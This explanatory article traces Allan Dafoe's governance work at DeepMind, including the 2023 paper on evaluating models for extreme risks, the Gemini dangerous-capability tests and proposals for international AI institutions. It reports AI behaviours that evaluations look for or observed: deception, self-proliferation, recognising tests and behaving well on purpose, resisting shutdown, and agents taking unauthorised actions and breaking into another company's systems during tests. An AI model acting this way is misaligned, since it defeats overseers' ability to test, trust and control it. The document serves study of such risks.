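# Allan Dafoe and DeepMind's Long-term Strategy and Governance Team, 2021 to 2023

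## Why Dafoe left Oxford for DeepMind, and what his team was for

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at the University of Oxford. In 2021 he moved to DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, to lead a small team of social scientists and governance researchers. His *AI Governance* (2022) defines AI governance as the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, together with the research and policy work meant to make this go well.

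The team began as the Long-term Strategy and Governance Team and has changed its name several times. Outsiders mostly know it for two 2023 papers, one on testing AI models for dangerous abilities and one on international institutions, and for its part in the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's published rules for managing severe risks from its most capable models. It is hard to say how much of the company's conduct is due to this team, because other teams, other companies and several governments were working on the same problems at the same time. Dafoe's reasons for the move are easier to establish, and his earlier research helps explain them.

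### The ideas he brought with him

Before 2016 Dafoe was a professor at Yale, where he worked on peace between great powers, according to his Oxford Martin School profile. He studied why liberal countries so seldom fight each other, and whether leaders go to war over reputation and honour. *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) reviewed the research on the second question.

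He had an older interest in who, if anyone, controls technological change. He described the academic dispute in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Scholars who study technology close up see people making choices, and many of them came to dismiss the idea that technology has a logic of its own, while those who look across centuries see trends that nobody in particular seems to have chosen. Dafoe thinks both groups are observing something real, and that competition connects the two. An earlier writer had said that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe responded that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A society can ignore a new technology until a rival adopts it and gains an advantage in wealth or arms, but then it has to follow or lose resources to the rival.

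His main case is Japan, which could give up making guns only as long as the West left it alone. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, as Dafoe tells it, the government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the craft died out. This lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived from the United States with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. About 15 years of upheaval followed, after which a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

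Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that Britain hardly picks its housing policy for fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has weakened a great deal, but he thinks national-security arguments still influence domestic politics. He gave the example of Britain's local power stations, which arguably suited its taste for local democracy but gave way to a national grid when they became too costly in wartime. He also conceded that few cases are as clear as Japan's, because people usually absorb outside pressure long before a warship arrives. This is a difficulty for the theory, because pressure that works through people's expectations is hard to distinguish from ideology or fashion.

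The idea of structural risk belongs to the same way of thinking. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts tended to sort the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. A structural risk comes from the social, economic or geopolitical conditions in which people develop and use a technology. One way to spot a structural risk is to ask whether the danger would stay about the same with a better-behaved user or a more careful engineer.

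Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example was the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced armies to mobilise quickly and all at once, and on one prominent reading this helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a general war, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. They acknowledged that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. They saw a possible parallel in nuclear deterrence. If AI made it easier to track missiles and submarines, a government might start to doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike, and so escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

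Conditions also shape technology. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. At the time, the new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would partly agree that this was an accident with particular people at fault, since they offered the structural view as a complement to the other two. But they argued that better engineers would have solved only part of the problem.

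The article ended by recommending that AI policy involve more social scientists and historians. It also recommended starting early on shared norms and institutions, because no company or country can remove a structural risk alone. Both recommendations later appeared in the job description of Dafoe's team.

### From Oxford to DeepMind

By GovAI's account, it grew out of the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which started at Yale in 2016, and the Governance of AI Program, which started at Oxford in 2017. Dafoe, by then an associate professor at Oxford, founded the centre in 2018 as part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute.

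By 2021 he was also informally advising Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and Shane Legg, one of its co-founders, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that does most tasks better than people do. He told 80,000 Hours that this advice could have a lot of impact, but that it has more from inside the company, because an insider understands which decisions the leadership is actually facing and can reach many more of the people who make them. Dafoe believes that at critical moments in history a great deal depends on who is in the room and what ideas they bring. He also rated Hassabis and Legg highly for their concern with safety and their judgement, and wanted to strengthen decision makers of that kind. He was an employee speaking publicly about his own chief executive, some four years after the event, so his account deserves some caution.

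This argument is in some tension with Dafoe's theory of history, in which the system often counteracts what individuals do. Judging from the interview, his answer seems to be that people who want to shape events should look for places where their effort will have a lasting effect. A company in a commercial race may not be such a place. On his own theory, a developer that slows down for safety may lose ground to one that does not, and then good advice to its chief executive will achieve little without rules that also bind its competitors.

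Oxford would not let Dafoe keep his post there while working at DeepMind, and GovAI's standing as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment. That forced the centre to leave, and it announced that it would become an independent nonprofit, with Dafoe staying on as co-leader. It had already been considering the change, because a nonprofit would involve much less administration and suit its members, most of whom worked elsewhere. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* page dates GovAI's independence to June 2021. When GovAI relaunched, Ben Garfinkel was acting director and Dafoe was president, a role in which he advised the organisation and joined research projects.

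### The conflict-of-interest objection

When GovAI posted its announcement on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, one commenter saw a severe conflict of interest. AI regulation can affect Alphabet's share price, and GovAI's research agenda included the question of when states should take control of AI companies, and with what legal tools. The concern was how that part of the agenda would fare with a DeepMind employee as co-leader. The commenter also wrote that Alphabet has a legal duty to maximise its share price, but later withdrew that claim while standing by the rest.

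After its relaunch, GovAI did not "currently" accept funding from private companies. A commenter wanted a rule for the future as well, arguing that the mere prospect of a grant can bias people. GovAI's representative agreed that such conflicts need managing, and added that the centre's policy work so far had seldom taken a view on whether there should be more or less regulation. The likely safeguards included a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia, and recusal for anyone with a clear conflict over a job candidate or a piece of research, such as a ranking of AI companies by how responsibly they behave.

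The policy GovAI later published went further on recusal than the reply had. People with a strong conflict of interest had to stay out of the decision and keep their opinions on it to themselves. The policy kept the word "currently" in its statement on funding. GovAI took no donations from for-profit organisations and would refuse any it believed might compromise its independence, but it did not rule out company money for good. Garfinkel, as director, had the final say on most matters. Dafoe, whose new job had prompted the objection, chaired the advisory board, which was due to become GovAI's board of trustees.

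Dafoe no longer sits on GovAI's board. His July 2024 biography still listed him as a trustee, but GovAI's 2026 *Team* page lists him as an affiliate, and none of the four directors works for an AI developer. The formal conflict of interest is therefore mostly gone. Recusal never did much to address the subtler half of the objection, that GovAI might avoid certain work, because a trustee can only recuse himself from studies that someone has proposed.

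### The team and its remit

The clearest early statement of the team's purpose is a hiring notice that a user named vishal posted on the EA Forum. It dates from before April 2023, when DeepMind merged with Google Brain to become Google DeepMind, and probably from soon after Dafoe's arrival. The company wanted several research scientists for a team "focused on helping DeepMind and the world prepare for a future with advanced AI". The researchers would map the risks and opportunities of AI from a long-term, global perspective, and recommend actions, norms and institutions that could improve decisions about it. Most of the fields listed in the notice were in the social sciences and humanities, including politics and international relations, economics, history, philosophy and ethics, but it also listed technology policy, institutional design and technical AI. Applicants needed a doctorate or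 equivalent experience and the ability to understand complicated political questions quickly. Technical knowledge of AI was preferred but not essential.

Under the notice, someone who led part of DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety commented that the technical researchers wanted close links with the new team, so that "governance mechanisms and alignment mechanisms can be co-designed". Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. A rule requiring companies to test their models, for example, is of little use until somebody knows how to run the test. The comment also mentioned a separate Ethics Team, so Dafoe's group was already one of several at the company concerned with the subject.

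By autumn 2024 the team's remit had grown. A Google DeepMind job advert with a September deadline described three areas of work. Frontier safety covered evaluating dangerous capabilities and helping to build the company's risk-management framework, frontier governance covered norms and institutions, and frontier planning covered forecasting. The list of disciplines now included national security, hardware and supply chains. "Frontier", which Dafoe calls almost a term of art, here means general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, such as Google's Gemini. In the 80,000 Hours interview he still described the team as "quite small" and said it worked with the company's technical safety, responsibility and policy teams.

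Public sources name few of the team's members. The OECD's *Lewis Ho* profile places Ho on the team, working mainly on institutional approaches to governing frontier AI, after he studied for a doctorate in economics at Stanford. It is less certain whether Joslyn Barnhart and Toby Shevlane, who had worked with Dafoe at GovAI, were members. Barnhart is now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, but GovAI's list of affiliates does not give her team. Shevlane, the first author of the 2023 paper on testing models, now runs a forecasting company called Mantic. His co-authorship with Dafoe does not by itself show that he was on the team.

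The team's name changed roughly as its work did. IGCC's profile *Allan Dafoe* gives his early title as senior staff research scientist and head of Long-term Strategy and Governance. Ho's undated profile uses "AGI Strategy and Governance", presumably an intermediate name. By July 2024 Dafoe was Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, and his duties included evaluations of dangerous capabilities and protocols for reducing risk. A vacancy from March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Researcher, Frontier Strategy & Governance* (2026), uses the current name, and GovAI's 2026 page lists Dafoe as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance. The title no longer includes "Safety", but it is unclear whether the testing work moved to another team at the same time.

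The group seems to belong with the lawyers and policy staff in the company's hierarchy. Stanford's *Tom Lue* profile describes Lue, a former general counsel of DeepMind, as the vice-president who oversees its legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams.

The team published very little in its first two years. Dafoe's list of selected publications includes many from 2021, but they are academic or GovAI work, such as a survey of machine-learning researchers and a study of the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The 2022 entries include the handbook chapter on AI governance and a paper with Jonas Sandbrink and others on developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), also published through GovAI that November, models when rival states will deploy a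 risky technology before they have learned to make it safer.

The team was small and still hiring, and its first job was to advise DeepMind's executives, which may be why it published little. Dafoe had estimated in 2020 that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written product, for example in the expertise people gain and the credibility they build. By that standard, a short publication list doesn't mean the team failed, but outsiders have almost nothing to judge it by before 2023, when its first DeepMind paper appeared.

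## The 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks

In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that AI companies test their most capable models for abilities that could cause a catastrophe. Companies would use the results to help decide whether to train a model, whether to release it and how closely to guard it.

Toby Shevlane is the first of the 21 authors and Dafoe the last. Ten of them worked at Google DeepMind, and the others came from OpenAI, Anthropic, GovAI, the Alignment Research Center and several universities and think tanks. Several of the ten belonged to other DeepMind teams. The paper lists only each author's employer, so it's unclear from the byline how much of the thinking came from Dafoe's group. His old colleagues Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung, who were at GovAI, also contributed, as did Jade Leung, who was by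 then at OpenAI. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he had worked very closely with Leung when he was at GovAI.

Other organisations had already begun such testing. ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, had checked whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread and sustain themselves without human help, before OpenAI and Anthropic released them widely. OpenAI had tested GPT-4's hacking skills and its ability to buy certain chemicals. Leung helped organise a workshop on such tests in February 2023. The paper added a general account of which abilities to look for and what a company should do when it finds one.

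### What the tests should look for

The argument starts from the fact that general-purpose models pick up abilities in training that their developers neither intend nor foresee. Existing tests measured properties such as bias, truthfulness and copying of copyrighted text, but very few measured the ability to do harm on a huge scale. The draft EU AI Act concentrated on risky uses of AI, but a model that can break into computer networks may be dangerous even if its developer sells it as a homework helper.

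Shevlane and colleagues define an extreme risk by the scale of possible damage, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental losses. They also include severe disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states or "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse". Erosion of public discourse is much harder to measure than a death toll, and it isn't obvious what test result would show that a model could cause it.

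A developer should ask what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. A dangerous capability evaluation tests for abilities such as attacking a network. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model tends to use its abilities in harmful ways that its developer did not intend. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities but does not present the list as complete.

| Capability | What a model could do |
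|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and avoid detection once inside |
| Deception | Construct believable lies, keep track of what to conceal, pass as a human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs, or get them to do things they otherwise would not |
| Political strategy | Plan how to gain and use influence among many competing actors |
| Weapons acquisition | Get hold of existing weapons or help to build new ones, including biological ones |
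| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them to setbacks |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or make existing ones better at dangerous tasks |
| Situational awareness | Know that it is a model, and tell whether it is in training, under test or in use |
| Self-proliferation | Break out of its local environment, earn money, and rent computers to run many other AI systems |

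The most dangerous cases would combine several of these skills. The model would not need to have them all itself, because a user, a hired worker or another AI system could supply the missing ones.

The rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. A developer therefore can't call such a model safe just because its customers seem well-meaning. The developer needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model will behave as intended. In *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, the company's post announcing the paper, Shevlane (2023) called for "an unusually high standard of safety" in these cases.

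Evidence about behaviour is harder to get. Alignment evaluations would look for a model that pursues goals of its own, seeks power, resists being shut down or colludes with other AI systems. A model's statement that it has no objection to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. Shevlane and colleagues suggest testing behaviour in as many settings as possible, including traps that tempt the model to misbehave, and studying its internal workings. They do not claim that anyone could yet do this well enough to be confident about a very capable model.

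### From training to release

The proposed workflow begins before training, when the developer tests weaker models, both earlier ones and small experimental versions of the planned one, to try to forecast what the full model will be able to do. The developer then repeats the tests at regular intervals during training.

If the results are worrying enough, the company should delay or pause the training run. It should find out why the ability or behaviour appeared, and then change the training method or settle for a smaller model. According to a footnote, it should also keep other work ready for the idle computers and avoid firm promises to customers or investors that a certain model will be out by a certain date. The advice about promises fits Dafoe's view of competition well, since such promises make it much harder for a company to stop. In a more mature system, an outside auditor or a regulator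 might have to approve a risky run.

Before release, the developer's own staff and outside researchers test the model, and independent auditors judge whether it is safe to deploy. Because this takes time, industry standards or regulation could set a minimum period for it. The results may be a reason not to release the model, or to change the terms of release, such as how many people can use the model, whether it can browse the web, and whether customers can train it further. The developer starts small and widens access as evidence of safety accumulates. After release, it monitors how people use the model, tests it again when an update could add risk, and withdraws it if necessary.

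The same reasoning applies to models that a company uses only internally. If its researchers use a powerful model as a coding assistant, the model could insert subtle flaws into their code. Shevlane and colleagues therefore wrote that internal use could also require testing a model's abilities and alignment beforehand.

The results inform decisions about transparency and security as well as training and deployment. Developers would report worrying findings to one another and to regulators, and share their risk assessments for criticism before release. They would also have to guard against their own staff, outside attackers (including governments) and the model itself. Suggested security measures include isolating the model from other systems, requiring two people to authorise any change to the infrastructure, and preparing a fast way to disable the model.

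*Model evaluation for extreme risks* also suggested that governments require outside audits of highly capable models. Google's later Frontier Safety Framework makes it easier to judge how far the company followed the paper's advice.

### Limits, hazards and what the method leaves out

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists six limitations of such testing, although it introduces them as "five limitations". Some dangers depend on the world outside the model, such as tools that others release later. Testers may fail to think of every route to a catastrophe. Tests may also miss some of a model's properties. For example, GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to reason step by step. A model that recognises a test could also behave well on purpose. Some abilities emerge only at larger scale, so small models may give no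 warning. There were also few outside auditors in 2023. Finally, people might put too much trust in a good result.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" describes four hazards of the testing itself. First, testing could spread dangerous abilities, since an attacker could use the test data, the prompting techniques or a model that researchers had deliberately made dangerous. Even learning that a model has a dangerous ability might help an attacker, just as the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was supposedly that it was possible.

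Another hazard is that developers may train their models to pass the tests, either by accident, if the test questions end up in the training data, or deliberately, as Volkswagen did with its emissions tests. Keeping some tests secret would help, but if companies repeatedly discard the models that fail, they may over time favour training methods that produce models good at looking safe.

Testing can also cause harm. ARC had used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a hacking test in July 2026. AISI found no resulting harm.

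The remaining hazard is that sharing results before release may worsen competition. A rival may learn that a product is coming and rush out its own, or discover that it has fallen behind and cut back on safety. As a compromise, Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers report important alignment problems promptly, but report dangerous abilities only once a model passes a high threshold, and wait until release to give the details.

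This is a structural risk in Dafoe's sense. The paper puts structural risks out of scope because they depend so heavily on factors external to the model, and it cites his article with Zwetsloot for the concept. Returning to his railway example, Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that no test of a train would have revealed how railways changed the way armies mobilised. The team's best-known method therefore does not cover the kind of risk Dafoe was known for identifying, and at least one of the method's side effects could make that risk worse.

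### How people received the paper

In *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety*, published in *Fortune* the next day, Kahn (2023) found the paper's existence more interesting than its specifics. OpenAI had refused to publish even basic information about GPT-4, and Google had said it would be less open about how it built its best models. Given this secrecy, Kahn thought it was good news that researchers from rival companies would agree on a shared approach to safety at all, but was unsure how long this could continue without a government to organise it. Antitrust law could also be an obstacle, and Google's president of global affairs had just asked for legal protection for companies that discuss safety with each other.

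Kahn also reported that many AI experts considered extreme risks outlandish, and that some saw talk of them as a cynical way to advertise AI and distract regulators from present harms, such as bias, the use of data without consent and badly paid labour. The paper doesn't really answer this criticism. It cites a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century, which shows that the concern was common but not that it was correct. But a test for dangerous abilities is useful to sceptics too, because it can show that a model lacks a feared ability.

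A more specific problem follows from Kahn's remark that models of the time could basically already carry out cyberattacks and deceive people. If so, having an ability on the list doesn't by itself make a model dangerous, and a company needs to know how much of that ability is too much. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests with a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers could see a model approaching a dangerous level, but they did not say what that level was. So a company could accept the whole proposal and still never find a result "sufficiently concerning" to make it stop.

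### The first full trial, on Gemini 1.0

In March 2024 Google DeepMind researchers published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, 2024), which describes a set of tests they had tried on the company's Gemini 1.0 models. Mary Phuong, the first author, had also co-written the 2023 paper. She had led a project on manipulation that included a game where a model tries to make an unsuspecting person say a chosen word. Only five of the 27 authors had worked on the 2023 paper, including Dafoe and Shevlane, who are listed last.

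The tests covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and self-reasoning, which is close to what the earlier paper called situational awareness. The company dealt with biological and similar threats separately. *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a report on a later Google model, includes Gemini 1.0's scores on these tests for comparison.

In the cybersecurity tests, the model had to break into a simulated server and retrieve hidden information. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest version, solved 28 of 76 challenges in the easiest set, 3 of 13 in DeepMind's own set and none of the 13 hardest. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the model, attributes the failures to the longer exploration and planning those challenges needed.

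The self-proliferation tasks included installing a Bitcoin wallet and setting up a language model on a rented server. Ultra completed none of the ten tasks, but it managed 16 of 45 intermediate steps. A score of zero doesn't show how far a model is from success, so the researchers also estimated how much help it would need. *Dangerous Capability Evals*, an undated talk by Phuong, explains the method. The model proposes several next steps, and a person picks the best one. If none of them works, the person supplies a solution, and the researchers measure how likely the model was to produce it. They express the help in bits, the unit of information. Choosing one option out of eight, for instance, supplies three bits. Ultra needed 13,026 bits to complete every task, and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, needed 11,046. The researchers hoped that a gradually changing number would let them predict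 when models would need no help.

In one study of persuasion, human volunteers believed they were talking to a chatbot that would help them learn, while the model had secret instructions to get them to do something unwise. The smaller Gemini 1.0 Pro got 43% of them to click on a suspicious link, compared with 18% for Ultra, but Ultra got more people to run unfamiliar code (14%, compared with 4% for Pro). Riviere and colleagues suspected that volunteers comply partly because they trust the setting of a paid study, which makes it hard to know how well the same model would persuade strangers online.

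Another study had the model argue for either the right or the wrong answer to a simple factual question. Ultra moved people towards the right answer about as well as a human persuader did (a mean shift of 21%, against 20%). It moved them towards the wrong answer by only about 1%, while the human moved them by 23%.

#### The test with one search

Dafoe described one of the self-reasoning tests to 80,000 Hours. The model gets questions about two historical events, one before its training data ends and one after, and it may make a single web search. It should search for the later event, since it may already know about the earlier one.

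To choose well without help, the model has to know roughly when its training data ends. It also has to work out that one event falls after that date, which the question doesn't mention, and choose accordingly. In some versions the researchers tell the model its cutoff date and the dates of the events. Comparing the versions should help show where a model goes wrong. If it succeeds only after being told its cutoff, it probably lacked knowledge about itself, and if it fails even with all the dates, it can't use such knowledge.

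The search test uses a harmless task to check how well a model reasons about its own condition. A model that does this well might also work out when it is being tested or how to get around a restriction. Dafoe said that Gemini did "not very well" on self-reasoning, and *Gemini* reports that, without hints, the models were generally unable to notice opportunities to change their own surroundings. A good score on the search test would have been harder to interpret, because a model could also pass by habitually looking up whatever seems most recent.

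#### The forecasts

The researchers also hired professional forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, from the Swift Centre, to estimate when models would reach certain scores. Dafoe found the forecasts thoughtful and wanted other developers to copy the exercise, though he accepted that nobody yet knew how well it worked. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong gave the dates as "2025 or 2027" for some of the levels at which the company would consider a model's abilities critical. The earlier date looks slightly too soon for Google's models. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company judged in mid-2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of its critical levels, although the model set off an early warning for help with cyberattacks.

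### The problem of elicitation

All of these scores depend on how hard the testers try to draw out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools or further training, which is called elicitation. A developer that wants to call a model safe has to estimate the most it can do, and a low score may only mean that the elicitation was poor. Dafoe pointed to Project Naptime, in which Google security researchers found that language models became much better at security tasks when given suitable tools and room to reason. According to Phuong's talk, a few weeks of work on elicitation raised DeepMind's test results by about 30%. A model's full ability can take months to become apparent, which is longer than many companies want to wait before a release.

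Wiblin objected in the 80,000 Hours interview that this threatened the whole approach, because if a company's safeguards depend on its tests and the tests miss a dangerous ability, the safeguards fail too. Dafoe agreed that the point was very important. His main answer was to release a model in stages, first to staff, then to growing groups of trusted testers and finally to the public, while keeping its weights (the numbers that make it work) private. The company can then add restrictions if somebody later discovers a new ability.

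That is a reasonable answer for Gemini, but it can't apply to models whose weights a company publishes, as Google does with its smaller Gemma models. Riviere and colleagues ran the same kinds of tests on Gemma 2 before its release and found limited abilities. They also argued that publishing it would add little to the overall risk, because larger and more powerful open models were already available. This may well have been true, but the argument depends on competitors' releases as well as the test results.

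The tests soon became less useful. By mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of the 76 easiest hacking challenges, 11 of DeepMind's own 13 and one of the 13 hardest. According to the paper *Gemini 2.5*, the three sets therefore gave little signal about progress between model generations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that reliable testing before release had become harder and dangerous abilities could go unnoticed, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

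## The 2023 proposals for international institutions and a definition of AGI

In July 2023, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues published *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a study of what international bodies could do about AI and how well they might work. It addresses the problem that a company can test its own models but can't make a competitor abroad do the same.

Three of the eleven authors, Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind. The other eight included the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Miles Brundage of OpenAI and several scholars of international relations. This paper is more clearly the work of Dafoe's team than the one on testing models, because Ho, the lead author, belonged to the team. Ho (2023) called the team AGI Strategy and Governance in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, so the team was using that name by August 2023.

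Ho and colleagues had discussed early work at a seminar in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. By the time they published, many people were proposing international bodies for AI. The UN Secretary-General had talked about an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the chair of the UK government's AI taskforce had earlier suggested a project like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, the company's post about the paper, Ho (2023) called such analogies a useful start but warned that AI will be unlike nuclear technology or particle physics. The paper therefore first identifies the jobs that need doing, then considers who could do them.

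### Why national rules may not be enough

Part of the argument concerns access to AI's benefits. Many countries lack the computing power, internet access or trained people to make good use of advanced AI, and companies may not design or price their products with those countries in mind. Conflicting national rules can also slow the spread of useful technology.

The risks also cross borders. Somebody in one country could use a model built in another to attack infrastructure in a third. A government with good rules for its own developers would still be exposed, so Ho and colleagues thought a country's regulation might fail to manage the risks even within its own borders.

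Governments also have a reason to keep their rules weak, because AI could give them geopolitical advantages. Opponents of regulation were already citing national competitiveness. Dafoe's Japanese example involves the same kind of competitive pressure. If each government expects the others to cheat, an agreement may need somebody to check compliance.

Also in July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments set safety standards for frontier models, consider licensing, and require developers to report to regulators. Barnhart was one of six lead authors and was credited with editing, convening and helping to set the direction. Dafoe appears only in the acknowledgements. At a roundtable that Google DeepMind hosted that month with CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, several participants thought industry might be carrying too much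 of the responsibility for managing risk.

Ho and colleagues identified eight functions that international efforts might need to perform, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as computer chips. They grouped these functions into four possible institutions and discussed the weaknesses of each. They did not advocate for any of the four, and wrote that they were not claiming their grouping was "the most promising".

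### A scientific commission, and the UN panel that resembles it

The Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI and how to manage them. Its main precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. Experts disagreed even about whether AI could cause human extinction. Ho and colleagues thought some preparations would have to start before the dangers were visible.

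"International Institutions for Advanced AI" questioned whether there was enough science for a commission on frontier AI to review. The IPCC's latest assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce. The paper also said that a commission with members from around the world would have more legitimacy, but might find it harder to agree on anything meaningful.

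In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established a body much like this, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members, and its first co-chairs are Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. According to the Panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its annual reports are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Ho and colleagues had recommended almost the same words, but they took them from the IPCC, and the UN could have done so too. Bengio worked on both the 2023 paper and the Panel, which connects the two but doesn't show that the paper influenced the Panel's design.

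The Panel works much faster than the IPCC, whose assessments take six or seven years. It released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The IPCC's pace would be too slow for AI. The Panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, as the Express Tribune reported in *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). In September the Panel published a brief on an incident that summer, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel concluded that stopping those agents did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents, particularly more capable ones.

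Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports because they are produced faster. He also describes an argument over politicisation much like the one Ho and colleagues expected. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the Panel and nominating its experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping the technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 experts work mainly for large American ones.

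Ho and colleagues had suggested that a less formal advisory panel might keep up better with the technology. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads, is not a UN publication and is closer to that idea.

### An organisation to set standards

The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly check that they did. Ho and colleagues took different lessons from several precedents:

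- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) shows how to make standards matter. States bar flights from places without ICAO certification, and they could similarly refuse to import AI from countries that the new organisation had not certified.
- The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, shows that standards can spread beyond an organisation's members. Many other states follow its rules because they think it is in their interest.
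- The IAEA inspects nuclear sites. A comparable regime for AI might detect and inspect large data centres, but the more intrusive the inspections, the harder it would be to get countries to agree to them.

One difficulty is that international standards usually take a long time to negotiate, and AI changes quickly. Another is that states might stay out if they suspected others of cheating or feared that inspectors would expose their secrets. Ho and colleagues noted that negotiations over verification often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention. They thought AI might be somewhat easier to monitor, because training an advanced model takes so much computing power.

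The current arrangements are much weaker. National AI safety institutes cooperate on methods of testing models through a network formed in 2024, but the network cannot impose standards on a country or inspect its data centres.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, made a stronger proposal. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reported that he wanted an American-led standards body to vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. FINRA is the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. According to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026), the industry would pay for the new body, technical experts would staff it and the US government would oversee it. It could carry out the outside audits that Shevlane and colleagues called for in 2023.

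Hassabis has also argued that international regulators need to act immediately, according to a Chinese-language report by TechNews (2026). By August he had stepped back from running the company day to day and was using the time to press for independent oversight, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026).

His proposal resembles the Governance Organization in its common standards, but it starts with one country. Ho and colleagues had considered something similar, a club of like-minded states, which they expected to reach decisions more easily but to have more trouble recruiting other countries later. China is the obvious concern. The idea of an international AI regulator was already common when the 2023 paper appeared, so the resemblance is not enough to credit the paper with his proposal.

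Google's leaders have differed in emphasis. Shane Legg said in April 2025 that AGI "can and should be regulated", according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025). The same article quotes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, telling a summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

### Sharing AI, and making it safer

The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership between governments and companies to get advanced AI to people who would otherwise go without it. One precedent is Gavi, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for vaccines in poor countries. The Collaborative could likewise buy access to existing AI models, or pay for new ones that work in neglected languages. More speculatively, governments could offer membership as a reward for accepting safety rules.

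Ho and colleagues were unsure that this would be a good use of development money. Access alone does little for a country that lacks the infrastructure and skills to use AI, and a general-purpose model is much easier to turn into a weapon than a vaccine is. The Collaborative might want to use powerful models defensively, for example to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure, but those models could be exceptionally dangerous if malicious actors obtained them.

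AI has no clear equivalent of Gavi in 2026. Companies that publish their models' weights, as Google does with Gemma, have done part of what the Collaborative was meant to do, but without its controls on who gets the technology.

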